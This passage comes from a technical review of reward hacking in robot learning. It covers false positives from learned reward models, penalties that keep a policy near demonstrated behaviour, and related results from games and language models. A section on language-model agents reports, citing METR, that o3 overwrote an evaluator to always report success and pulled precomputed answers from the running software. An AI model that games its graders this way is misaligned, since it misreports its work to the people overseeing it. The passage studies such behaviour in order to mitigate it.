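Liang and colleagues' own model, Robometer, estimates both progress and success from video. They trained it on more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot. For successful demonstrations, they treated progress as rising steadily from 0 to 1. This doesn't work for failures, where a robot may advance and then drop the object, so they also trained Robometer to identify the better of two recordings.

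Liang and colleagues created some of the worse examples artificially. They played parts of successful recordings backwards to show progress being undone, and paired recordings with the wrong instruction to teach the model that doing a different task earns no reward. Leaving out the reversed recordings most reduced the model's ability to rank attempts on unfamiliar robots and scenes.

### RoboReward and the wrong object

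Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with RoboReward, an earlier model that scores a robot's progress from 1 to 5. They used each model to provide rewards for training π0, another general policy, on a real arm. The task was to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. They trained with DSRL, which steers the policy by choosing its input noise.

At every step, the robot received a reward of −1 plus the model's estimate of progress, between 0 and 1. An attempt ended as a success if Robometer estimated the chance of success at above 0.6, or if RoboReward gave its top score of 5. People only had to reset the scene. In tests of 20 attempts, the success rate rose from 20 per cent to 85 per cent with Robometer and to 55 per cent with RoboReward after about 40 minutes of practice.

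The two models differed more sharply in their verdicts during training:

| Reward model | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 88% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 0% |

RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm was handling something other than the bowl. This ended the attempt early, so the robot received a higher return for handling the wrong object and lost the chance to practise the task. The policy still improved, perhaps because some of RoboReward's progress scores were accurate.

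In a second task, the arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. The reward model determined when the arm moved on to the second stage. Training with Robometer raised success from 20 to 70 per cent, while training with RoboReward left it at 20. The original policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often wrongly gave this a score of 5. After training, the arm still frequently dropped the corn in other parts of the dish rack. The false positives didn't correct this habit, and the results don't show whether they made it more common.

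The reward for this task made it especially valuable to pass the first stage. Each step earned −2 plus estimated progress until the corn was judged to be in the pot, and −1 plus estimated progress afterwards, so no step in the second stage could earn less than a step in the first. This encourages a robot to advance when the judge is accurate, but it also rewards the robot whenever a false judgment lets it advance.

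The developers of one model ran these tests against a rival, and they chose the tasks and the cut-off for each model. RoboReward was designed mainly to score complete recordings, not to supply a reward at every step. The sample was also small. Even if each of Robometer's 18 positive verdicts had a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, all 18 would be right about one time in twenty.

*CriticHack* later found the same kind of error in Robometer, so a reward model that shows no such error with one policy in one scene may still fail with others. The repair to the reward in that study is one of the few whose effect on the trained policy has been measured.

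### Why tests on recorded video can mislead

The gap between RoboReward and Robometer looked much smaller on recordings. Liang and colleagues tested both on 100 recorded attempts, 70 of which had failed. They measured F1, which is high only if a model catches most failures and raises few false alarms. Robometer scored 0.81 and RoboReward 0.74.

Averaged over the seven tasks, Robometer missed 23 per cent of the failures and RoboReward 31 per cent. Nobody could have predicted from those figures that one model would make no false positives in training and the other 45. The tests used different tasks from training and a different rule for combining the models' outputs, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But there are also more general reasons to expect such a gap.

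A test on recordings weights each of the model's mistakes by how often it appears in those recordings. During training, the policy determines which situations the model judges. If π0 often picks up the wrong object, a model that can't tell the objects apart will repeatedly misjudge the result, even if few of the test recordings show that situation. Training can then make the situation even more common, as with the tilted card. At that point, the model's average accuracy matters less than whether the policy can reach a situation the model misjudges.

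Tests on recorded attempts are still useful. Liang and colleagues used three versions of Robometer to train policies in simulation to close a drawer and a microwave. The versions that ranked recorded attempts more accurately also helped the policies learn faster, across five training runs each. However, reinforcement learning could eventually solve these tasks with a plain success reward, and the experiment measured speed of learning, not resistance to exploitation. Recorded tests therefore give good reason to reject a reward model that scores poorly, but they aren't enough to show that a model can be trusted.

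A person can check the judge directly by reviewing some of the attempts it accepts during training. If only a few attempts can be reviewed, accepted ones are the best place to look for exploits of the success test, because rejected attempts earn no reward for success. If 10 per cent of the accepted attempts were failures, a random sample of 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one. The reviewer would need a better view than the judge had, and would have to repeat the check as the policy changed.

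### When the robot practises in a learned simulator

This check becomes harder when the attempts are simulated. A world model is a network that acts as a learned simulator by predicting what will happen next, often as video. Liang and colleagues used a world model called DreamZero to generate several possible futures for a real robot arm, and used Robometer to rank them. This raised the success rate on one task from 20 to 70 per cent.

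Either DreamZero or Robometer can now be wrong. DreamZero might generate a video in which a loosely held object stays in the gripper, and Robometer might correctly score that video as a success even though the real object would fall. Choosing the highest-scoring prediction favours such mistakes. If each of ten predictions had an independent 5 per cent chance of falsely showing success, at least one would do so about 40 per cent of the time, and it could outrank a more realistic one.

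Liang and colleagues don't report this failure, and their robot acted in the real world, where the next camera images can show that a prediction was wrong. A policy that practised entirely inside a learned simulator wouldn't get that correction. If simulated objects never slipped, the policy could learn to rely on that, and a reviewer who watched only the generated videos would see it succeed. Human demonstrations could supply real examples, but mostly of the movements people had recorded. To find errors in other movements, engineers would have to run the policy on a real robot from time to time and add the results to the simulator's training data.

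## Theory of keeping a policy close to demonstrated behaviour

Reviewing the attempts a judge accepts can reveal an exploit only after the robot has started using it. Engineers can also limit how far training moves the policy from demonstrated behaviour, so that a faulty reward does less damage. Theory gives some guidance on how well such limits work, but most proofs assume a simpler setting than a robot at work.

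### How rarely an imperfect reward is safe

In this theory, the proxy is the reward used in training, and the true reward measures what people want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans the same set of rooms, but hackable if the robot can choose rooms at random. Cleaning only the attic, in 60 per cent of runs, earns 0.6 from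 the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Cleaning the attic in 50 per cent of runs and the kitchen in every run earns only 0.5 from the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, which a robot doesn't have, but there is no obvious reason a larger space would be safer.

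Almost any practical robot reward is therefore probably hackable in this sense. This means only that some harmful change of policy would raise the reward, and training may never produce that change. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation. Demonstrations can help with both.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

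A common limit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, also widely used in training language models. It measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, here the base policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

Training maximises the expected reward minus β times this quantity. To keep the calculation simple, let a stand for a whole attempt rather than a single movement. The best policy is then

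π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(a) and substitute the result into the training objective:

Σ π(a)r(a) − β KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained. The last KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) derives the same exponential form with Lagrange multipliers.

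Suppose a base policy succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts, fails in 69.9 per cent and exploits the reward in 0.1 per cent. Success earns 1, failure 0 and the exploit 2. The formula gives:

| β | True success | Exploit | Failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 30% | 0.1% | 69.9% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.8% | 23.5% | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 66% | 33% | 1.0% | 1.32 |
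| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% | 1.99 |

As the penalty weakens, true success first rises and then collapses, while the average reward keeps rising. An engineer who chose β by average reward would choose the worst policy in the table.

The collapse happens because training multiplies the ratio of exploits to successes by exp((2 − 1)/β). That factor is about 7 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. From a starting ratio of 1 to 300, only the larger factor makes exploits outnumber successes.

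If the exploit earns a reward of only 1, the same as a true success, the factor is exp(0) = 1, and exploits remain 1/300 as common as true successes at every β. At β = 0.1, the policy would succeed in 99.7 per cent of attempts. A yes-or-no judge that wrongly accepts an exploit gives it a reward of 1, so in principle such a judge is much safer than a score that an exploit can push above the reward for success.

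This protection holds only if the exploit and the real task earn exactly the same return. If the exploit finishes ten steps sooner and the discount factor is 0.97, success earns a return of only 0.74 when the exploit earns 1. At β = 0.1, this difference increases the ratio of exploits to successes about 14-fold.

The policy must also control the outcome of each attempt. In the earlier memory-card example, tilting the card earned a reward more often than trying to insert it, because many insertions failed. Training can make the policy try insertion more often, but the formula doesn't make insertion more likely to succeed. At β = 0.1, the share of attempts that tilt the card would rise from 5 to 82 per cent, and real success would fall from 30 to 11 per cent, even though the judge's output is only yes or no.

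Finally, the reference policy must stay fixed. If engineers train at β = 0.2, make the result the new reference and train again at β = 0.2, they get the same policy as they would from one round at β = 0.1. In the first example, true success would fall from 66 per cent after one round to 1 per cent after two. Periodically retraining the base policy on the robot's own improved behaviour may weaken the penalty in a similar way.

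Robot training only partly meets these conditions. Yes-or-no rewards are common, but contact and sensor noise mean that the policy doesn't fully determine what happens, and most algorithms discount later rewards. The probability of a whole attempt is also hard to calculate, so developers usually penalise individual actions. If both policies draw actions from normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL penalty for one step is ‖μ − μ₀‖²/(2σ²), where μ and μ₀ are their mean actions. This has the same form as the squared-distance penalty in *RL Token*.

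A robot may act unsafely during training even if its final policy would be safe. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) notes that a KL penalty gives only limited safety guarantees in this period.

### Choosing from the best demonstrated behaviour

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit, quantilization, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks demonstrated behaviour by the proxy and picks at random from the best fraction q, rather than choosing the highest-scoring action.

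Setting q = 0.1 in the first example would keep the best tenth of the base policy's attempts. Exploits rank highest but are only 0.1 per cent of all attempts, so true successes make up the other 9.9 per cent. The resulting policy exploits the reward in 1 per cent of attempts and succeeds in 99 per cent, which is better than the KL penalty achieved at any β. The result would be the same if the exploit earned 200 instead of 2, because the selection depends only on how the attempts rank.

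No behaviour can become more than 1/q times as common as it was in the demonstrations. Expected harm therefore grows by at most the same factor:

expected harm ≤ (expected harm of the demonstrations) / q

A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the demonstrators to cause any given kind of harm, including one nobody has thought of. If demonstrators damage a socket once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 1,000.

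The limit on harm doesn't guarantee good performance. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization offers the best guarantee when the proxy can overestimate performance but can't underestimate it by more than a fixed amount. If the proxy can underestimate performance by as much as 1, the guaranteed performance at q = 0.1 drops by 9, which makes the guarantee useless for rewards between 0 and 1. If errors are unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

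Carey also considers methods that mix imitation with reward, including Nair and colleagues' Q-filter. He points out that these methods were not designed for a faulty reward and can incur arbitrarily large losses, since they may choose actions that no demonstrator took.

He tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards:

- A car had to reach a finish line on a hill as soon as possible, but earned reward for being far to the right.
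- A one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but earned reward for leaning forwards.
- A pinball player earned the game's score, but was not supposed to trap the ball between two bumpers.

Reinforcement learning exploited all of these rewards. The car stayed on the hill without finishing, the hopping robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers, which cloned only the highest-scoring human recordings, did better on the true measure in all three tasks.

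However, the quantilizers rarely did better than cloning all the recordings. On the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation, while those with larger q were only slightly better than imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Pinball, so it did not predict where the method would work best. Carey used five training runs per method and notes that a cloned quantilizer only approximates the ideal one.

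A shortage of recordings makes quantilization difficult for robots. Carey had 3,835 recordings of the hopping task, so the best 1 per cent was still about 38. Many of the physical robots described earlier learned from 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the best tenth of those would be two or three. Engineers could instead run the cloned policy many times and rank its attempts, but that takes time on the robot.

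The selection also has to apply to whole attempts, because a robot that picked from the better half of its options at each of ten decisions could make some sequences of actions 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common. Repeating the selection on the robot's own behaviour has a similar effect. With q = 0.1, three rounds would raise exploits in the example from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, 10 per cent and finally 100 per cent.

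### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL penalty can also fail when a few outcomes have enormous rewards. Kwa and colleagues model the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and examine how often the error is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies can achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, while their true performance may be no better.

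Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion attempts. A policy that raises their share to 1 per cent gains at least 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A policy that instead gets rewards above a million once in 100,000 attempts also gains at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. There is then no best policy under a KL penalty of any strength, because Z is infinite.

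Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise true performance without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and their counterexample shows that the result can fail if the proxy is only right on average at every level of true performance. They tested two language reward models, which appeared light-tailed, but they expect that errors are not independent of true value in practice.

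Most rewards for robot manipulation avoid the heavy-tail problem because they have a maximum. If an attempt can earn at most 1, extremely rare attempts add little to the average reward. Rewards for speed in a simulator are more vulnerable because they have no such limit. Skalse and colleagues describe a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and improved on earlier results so much that it broke the simulator. Some discriminator rewards are also unlimited unless engineers cap them, as Tsao and colleagues did.

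Setting a maximum reward does not prevent exploitation by itself, though. In the first example, every reward was between 0 and 2, and the policy still exploited the reward 99 per cent of the time when the penalty was weak.

### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

The base policy is usually a learned imitation of the demonstrators, so a robot can stay close to it without staying close to them. Suppose people never force a jammed plug, but the base policy would do so 0.1 per cent of the time. A robot that copied the base policy exactly would have no KL penalty, but its KL divergence from the demonstrators would be infinite because it would sometimes do something they never do.

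In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a careful imitator has to give some probability to reward-maximising actions that were never demonstrated. They study an ideal imitator that considers every program that could explain the demonstrations and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that predicts the demonstrator, there is a longer one that makes identical predictions until some new event occurs, and then predicts actions that maximise the reward. Until that event, the demonstrations fit both programs equally well, so if the second is ten bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the first one's weight.

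A robot can exploit that small probability. Once the new event occurs, it can switch to nearly reward-maximising behaviour while keeping the total KL divergence to at most about ten bits (7 nats). More demonstrations help only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

One experiment tested part of the argument on a language model that played a teacher talking to a student. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and the total KL divergence had a fixed limit. With a limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too and received a neutral score. Switching to silence used much of the allowed divergence early on, but staying silent added very little. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher moved partway towards the same behaviour.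 Another language model rated the original teacher above the trained one in 85 per cent of comparisons at 10 nats and 89 per cent at 20.

This suggests that engineers should count the KL divergence over a whole attempt. An average of 0.02 nats per step allows a total of 10 nats over 500 steps, and most of that might come from a single decision. If a base policy picks up the wrong object 5 per cent of the time, a policy that always does so diverges from it by only ln 20, or about 3 nats. Once the robot has picked up the object, it can then follow the base policy without adding to the divergence.

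The theorem doesn't cover today's robots, whose imitators are neural networks and don't weigh every possible program. Robots often encounter unfamiliar situations, where their imitators can be overconfident instead of unsure. The penalty would then keep the robot close to a poor prediction of what the demonstrator would do.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Where the models differ, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. If the true demonstrator is among the models, a policy that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody knows how to compute the ideal version efficiently. Robot systems with human takeovers have someone available to help,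 but that person usually decides when to step in and may not notice that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

### Penalising visited states instead of actions

A policy can choose nearly the same actions as its demonstrators and still reach very different states. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, illustrate this with a simulated insulin controller. Their proxy reward gives the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health, so a policy trained on it gives slightly less insulin each time. Its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a robot arm that adds a few millimetres to each movement can drift far from the demonstrated path.

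Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. If μ gives these frequencies for the trained policy and μ₀ for the base policy, their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1

Training maximises

J − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − ρ²)

where J is the average proxy reward, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, and ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under that policy. They prove a lower limit on how much true reward the trained policy gains over the base policy. If the limit is above zero, the trained policy is better. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee.

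In the earlier example with an exploit worth 2, the correlation is 0.99, even though the policy that earns the most proxy reward never succeeds. The formula gives λ ≈ 0.063, and the best policy then succeeds in 97 per cent of attempts and uses the exploit in the other 3 per cent. The theorem guarantees at least 92 per cent. Each attempt is a single choice here, so the improvement over the KL penalty comes entirely from the chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does.

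But engineers have to estimate the correlation, which is hard when exploits are rare. A sample of 100 attempts by this base policy has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no exploits. In such a sample, the proxy would agree with the true reward every time, so the estimated correlation would be 1, the penalty would be zero, and training would favour the exploit.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on five tasks, none of which involved a robot arm. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs for four of the tasks, with rewards for the traffic and glucose tasks in thousands. In the fifth, a language task, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

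| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visited states and actions did best among the methods trained on the proxy, and its advantage was largest on the glucose and grid-world tasks. These results use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that engineers couldn't choose the strength this way in practice.

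Their own method trains the policy against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. It did better in the worst case, but it also needs a value for the correlation. They chose values between 0.3 and 0.9 by trying several and comparing worst-case results, and they say there is no principled way to choose.

The earlier method also had a practical fault. It uses a discriminator to estimate how much more often the trained policy visits a state than the base policy does. The discriminator had too little training, so some policies still visited states that the base policy never reached. More training greatly reduced these visits.

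The guarantees don't cover a policy that does anything the base policy never does, which is a serious restriction for robots. Engineers may want a faster insertion or a new grasp, but either can take the robot outside the guarantees. A discriminator trained on a few dozen demonstrations might also react to irrelevant differences, such as the position of an unused block. Running the base policy many times would provide more data, though not for behaviour it never produces.

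### Treating the reward as evidence

The methods described so far take the proxy reward as given and limit how hard the robot pursues it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the proxy as evidence of what its designer wants. The robot infers which true rewards could have led a designer to write that proxy for the training environment. In a new environment, it avoids behaviour that might be bad under some of those rewards.

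Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving an object to a shelf, and the only object in the training scenes is a cup. The reward fits both "move the cup" and "move any object". In a kitchen with several objects, a cautious robot would move the cup, which is right under either interpretation. The method doesn't require demonstrations, but it uses knowledge of the training environment in a similar way, to judge where the reward is reliable.

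The central assumption of inverse reward design is that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains. This assumption did not hold in many of the robot failures described earlier. The Lego arm, for example, flipped its brick in the same simulator for which researchers had designed the reward. Inverse reward design is better suited to a robot that behaves well in the laboratory and then moves somewhere new. It also requires the robot to compare many possible rewards, which could be slow when it takes hours of training to find out what behaviour each one produces.

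### Screening new experience

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that limits which data the robot learns from, rather than how far its policy can move. The method first trains a reward model and a critic on data that contains no exploits. When a new step earns a reward that differs clearly from the model's prediction, the algorithm trains two copies of the robot's policy, one on the existing data and one on that data plus the new step. It then estimates the return of both copies with the current reward model and critic, and stores the new step only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

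Suppose a robot presses a hidden button and receives an unexpected reward. A copy of the policy trained on this step would return to the button, but the current reward model assigns a low value to that behaviour, so the algorithm discards the step. If the robot instead found a shorter route to the goal, training on that step would raise the estimated return, and the algorithm would keep it.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, with ten training runs each. In one control task, an arm could earn a bonus of 50 by staying in a small region for 15 frames. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the faulty rewards, while agents trained with the method did about as well as those trained on the true reward. For the control tasks, random movement provided enough exploit-free starting data.

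The comparisons also show how much the method depends on that starting data. Without it, the method did no better than ordinary learning on the one task where this was tested. Freezing the reward model after the first stage, with no screening, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Screening mattered when the starting model contained errors. In one grid world, removing it led the policy to exploit the reward model, and true performance fell sharply.

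Opryshko and colleagues also calculated whether a penalty on visited states could have ranked a policy trained on the true reward above both the starting policy and the exploiting one. For one grid world, no penalty strength did this in any run, and for the others the result depended on how they built the policies. A penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit could also rule out the improvement they wanted. They calculated this for finished policies, so it doesn't show what training with the penalty would have produced.

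If the estimated returns are always within ε of the true ones, accepting a step can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with rejecting it, but these losses could add up over many accepted steps. A robot might get its exploit-free data from demonstrations, as Opryshko and colleagues suggest, but comparing the two copies also requires running them. All the main tests ran them in the simulator. A learned simulator worked in one small grid world, which is much easier to predict than contact between a plug and a socket.

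Exploit-free data also doesn't help if the reward model learns the fault from it. In the two-block task, the demonstrations include reward whenever the upper block is in the right place. A model trained on them could give the same reward even if the gripper never lets go, and the screening would accept that behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the boat race, where a reward model that had learned to value the targets would let the boat keep circling.

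## Tests on game-playing and language-model agents

Experiments on games and language models provide some evidence that the robot experiments do not. In games, researchers have turned individual uses of demonstrations on and off, and have tested whether agents exploit a learned reward. They have also trained language models on demonstrations that contained exploits and measured the models' later behavior.

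### How robot and language-model training correspond

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. When the model works as an agent, it also writes commands, and a program runs them and adds the results to the text. The reward comes from a reward model, or from software such as tests for a piece of code.

Most of the methods used on robots have a counterpart:

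| Robot | Language model |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples |
| Penalty for moving away from the base policy | KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model |
| Demonstrations in the replay buffer | Expert solutions mixed into the training batches |
| Success classifier or general reward model | Reward model, or another language model acting as judge |
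| Sensor rule | Set of software tests |

Fine-tuning makes each token of a worked example more likely, given the tokens before it. The examples may come from people or from another model, and developers call the second case distillation.

The KL penalty is easier to calculate for a language model than for a robot. A language model outputs a probability for each token it generates, and the product of these is the probability of the whole response. Developers can therefore penalise the divergence over a complete response.

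Mixing expert solutions into the batches resembles demonstration replay, although many language-model algorithms have no critic. One of them, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a group of eight contains one expert solution that passes the tests, one exploit that also passes, and six failures. The expert solution and the exploit each have an advantage of about 1.7, and each failure has about −0.6. The expert solution gives the model an example of honest success, but it doesn't make training favor the solution over the exploit. Replaying demonstrations on a robot has the same weakness when an exploit earns as much reward as completing the task.

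### Where the comparison breaks down

A robot's action is usually a short list of numbers, and a small change in the numbers makes a small change in the movement. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and changing one token can reverse the meaning of a program. Language models therefore have no close equivalent to the limit on a residual policy's correction. A KL penalty restricts how much the token probabilities change, but it does little to limit the consequences of any one choice. A coding agent can also write and run almost any program, so it has many more possible exploits than a robot arm working above a table.

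Another difference is that developers pretrain a language model on a vast amount of human text, some of which discusses cheating and rewards, before they show it any worked examples. In one experiment, Anthropic fine-tuned pretrained models on artificial documents that discussed reward hacking. The models then exploited rewards more often if the documents described a setting where reward hacking occurred, and less often if they described one where it did not. The change often survived further training. A language model's base policy can therefore pick up a tendency to exploit rewards from text that nobody meant as a demonstration.

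The third difference is that a language-model agent can sometimes read or edit its grader. A robot might hide an object from the camera, but it can't normally rewrite the classifier that judges the image, whereas a coding agent may have access to its scoring program's files. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, describes several cases involving OpenAI's model o3. When asked to solve programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the evaluator with code that always reported success. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, it searched the running software for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that.

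Agents may exploit a grader more often when they can read it. METR found exploits in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one collection of tasks, and in about 30 per cent on another where the model could see the whole scoring function. METR also gives other possible reasons for the difference, including that the second set of tasks may have been harder.

### Demonstrations and a learned reward in Atari games

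Video games provided an early test of combining demonstrations with a learned reward. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score, which they also blacked out on the screen. The reward came from a model trained on comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. Christiano and colleagues had introduced this method a year earlier.

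Training used an expert player's demonstrations in up to three ways. The agent first learned to imitate them. The researchers then kept them permanently in its replay buffer and added an imitation loss to its training. In some runs, they also generated comparisons for the reward model in which a clip from a demonstration was always preferred to a clip from the agent just after it had learned to imitate.

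These agents had no separate policy network and usually chose the action with the highest Q(s,a), so the imitation loss acted on the critic, training it to rate the demonstrator's action above every other action by a set margin. Where the critic rates another action higher, this loss pushes it back towards the demonstrator's choice, whereas the Q-filter that Nair and colleagues used on their simulated arm drops the imitation loss. Ibarz and colleagues also tried fading the loss out during training, but found no significant improvement.

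In most runs, a program compared the clips and picked the one with the higher game score. This let the researchers run many versions and measure how well the learned reward matched the true one. Each version had three runs of 50 million steps on each game, with up to 6,800 comparisons.

Removing the demonstrations had a large effect on four games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert). Without demonstrations, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where an untrained agent rarely finds anything worth rewarding. Demonstrations made little difference on most of the other games, and they made the results worse on Enduro, a racing game that the expert played relatively badly.

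The extra comparisons improved performance on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye but hurt it on Breakout. Good Breakout players send the ball through a gap so that it bounces behind the wall of bricks, but the demonstrator had not done this. Because the reward model learned to prefer the demonstrations, it undervalued this better strategy.

These comparisons isolate the effect of demonstrations on performance. Ibarz and colleagues tested for exploitation of the reward model in a separate experiment. They took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better on any game than one trained alongside its reward model, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. It did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted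 reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

The frozen reward models came from training that had included demonstrations, so demonstrations had not made the rewards safe to optimise without further correction. But the experiment compared frozen and updated reward models, and did not compare new agents with and without demonstrations, so it can't show whether anchoring agents to demonstrations would have slowed the exploitation. When the researchers kept collecting comparisons during training, they found no persistent exploitation, because annotators could mark down an exploit once it became common.

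Agents trained on human judgments did clearly worse than those trained on the program's judgments on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Annotators had been asked to judge only what happened in each clip, but they seemed to favour clips in which the agent was exploring in a particular direction. The resulting rewards contained what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated some fruitless behaviour. Keeping demonstrations in the agents' buffers and using an imitation loss throughout didn't prevent this, though there was no version without them to show whether they helped.

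### AlphaStar and the value of staying near human play

AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, was a much larger test of human data. Google DeepMind (2019) announced that the agent had reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. Players build an economy and command hundreds of units, and AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why practice alone was not enough. If an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units starts to build aircraft but uses them badly, it loses more often, so training discourages it from building them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft successfully.

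They used human games in three parts of training:

- In the starting policy, the agent learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. It then trained further on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players.
- In the penalty, reinforcement learning included a KL term that held the agent's action probabilities close to those of the imitated policy.
- In the reward, the agent was sometimes given a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player had constructed the first 20 buildings and units. It earned extra reward for following that strategy.

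The main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data contributed by running smaller experiments on one map with one of the game's three races. They rated the resulting agents on the Elo scale, where differences in rating predict match results.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
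| Reinforcement learning from the imitated policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies as well | 1,540 |

On the usual Elo scale, a player with an 84-point lead wins about 62 per cent of matches, and one with a 380-point lead wins about 90 per cent. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitated policy was therefore only modestly better than imitation alone, and most of the further gain came from keeping the policy close to human play during training. Earlier experiments on simulated robots also found that a cloned starting policy could quickly lose its value once reinforcement learning began.

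AlphaStar surpassed the policy it had learned by imitation, despite the penalty. In online games against people, the agents trained only by imitation had an average rating of 3,699 on the game's scale. The three final agents, one for each race, were rated from 5,835 to 6,275, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players.

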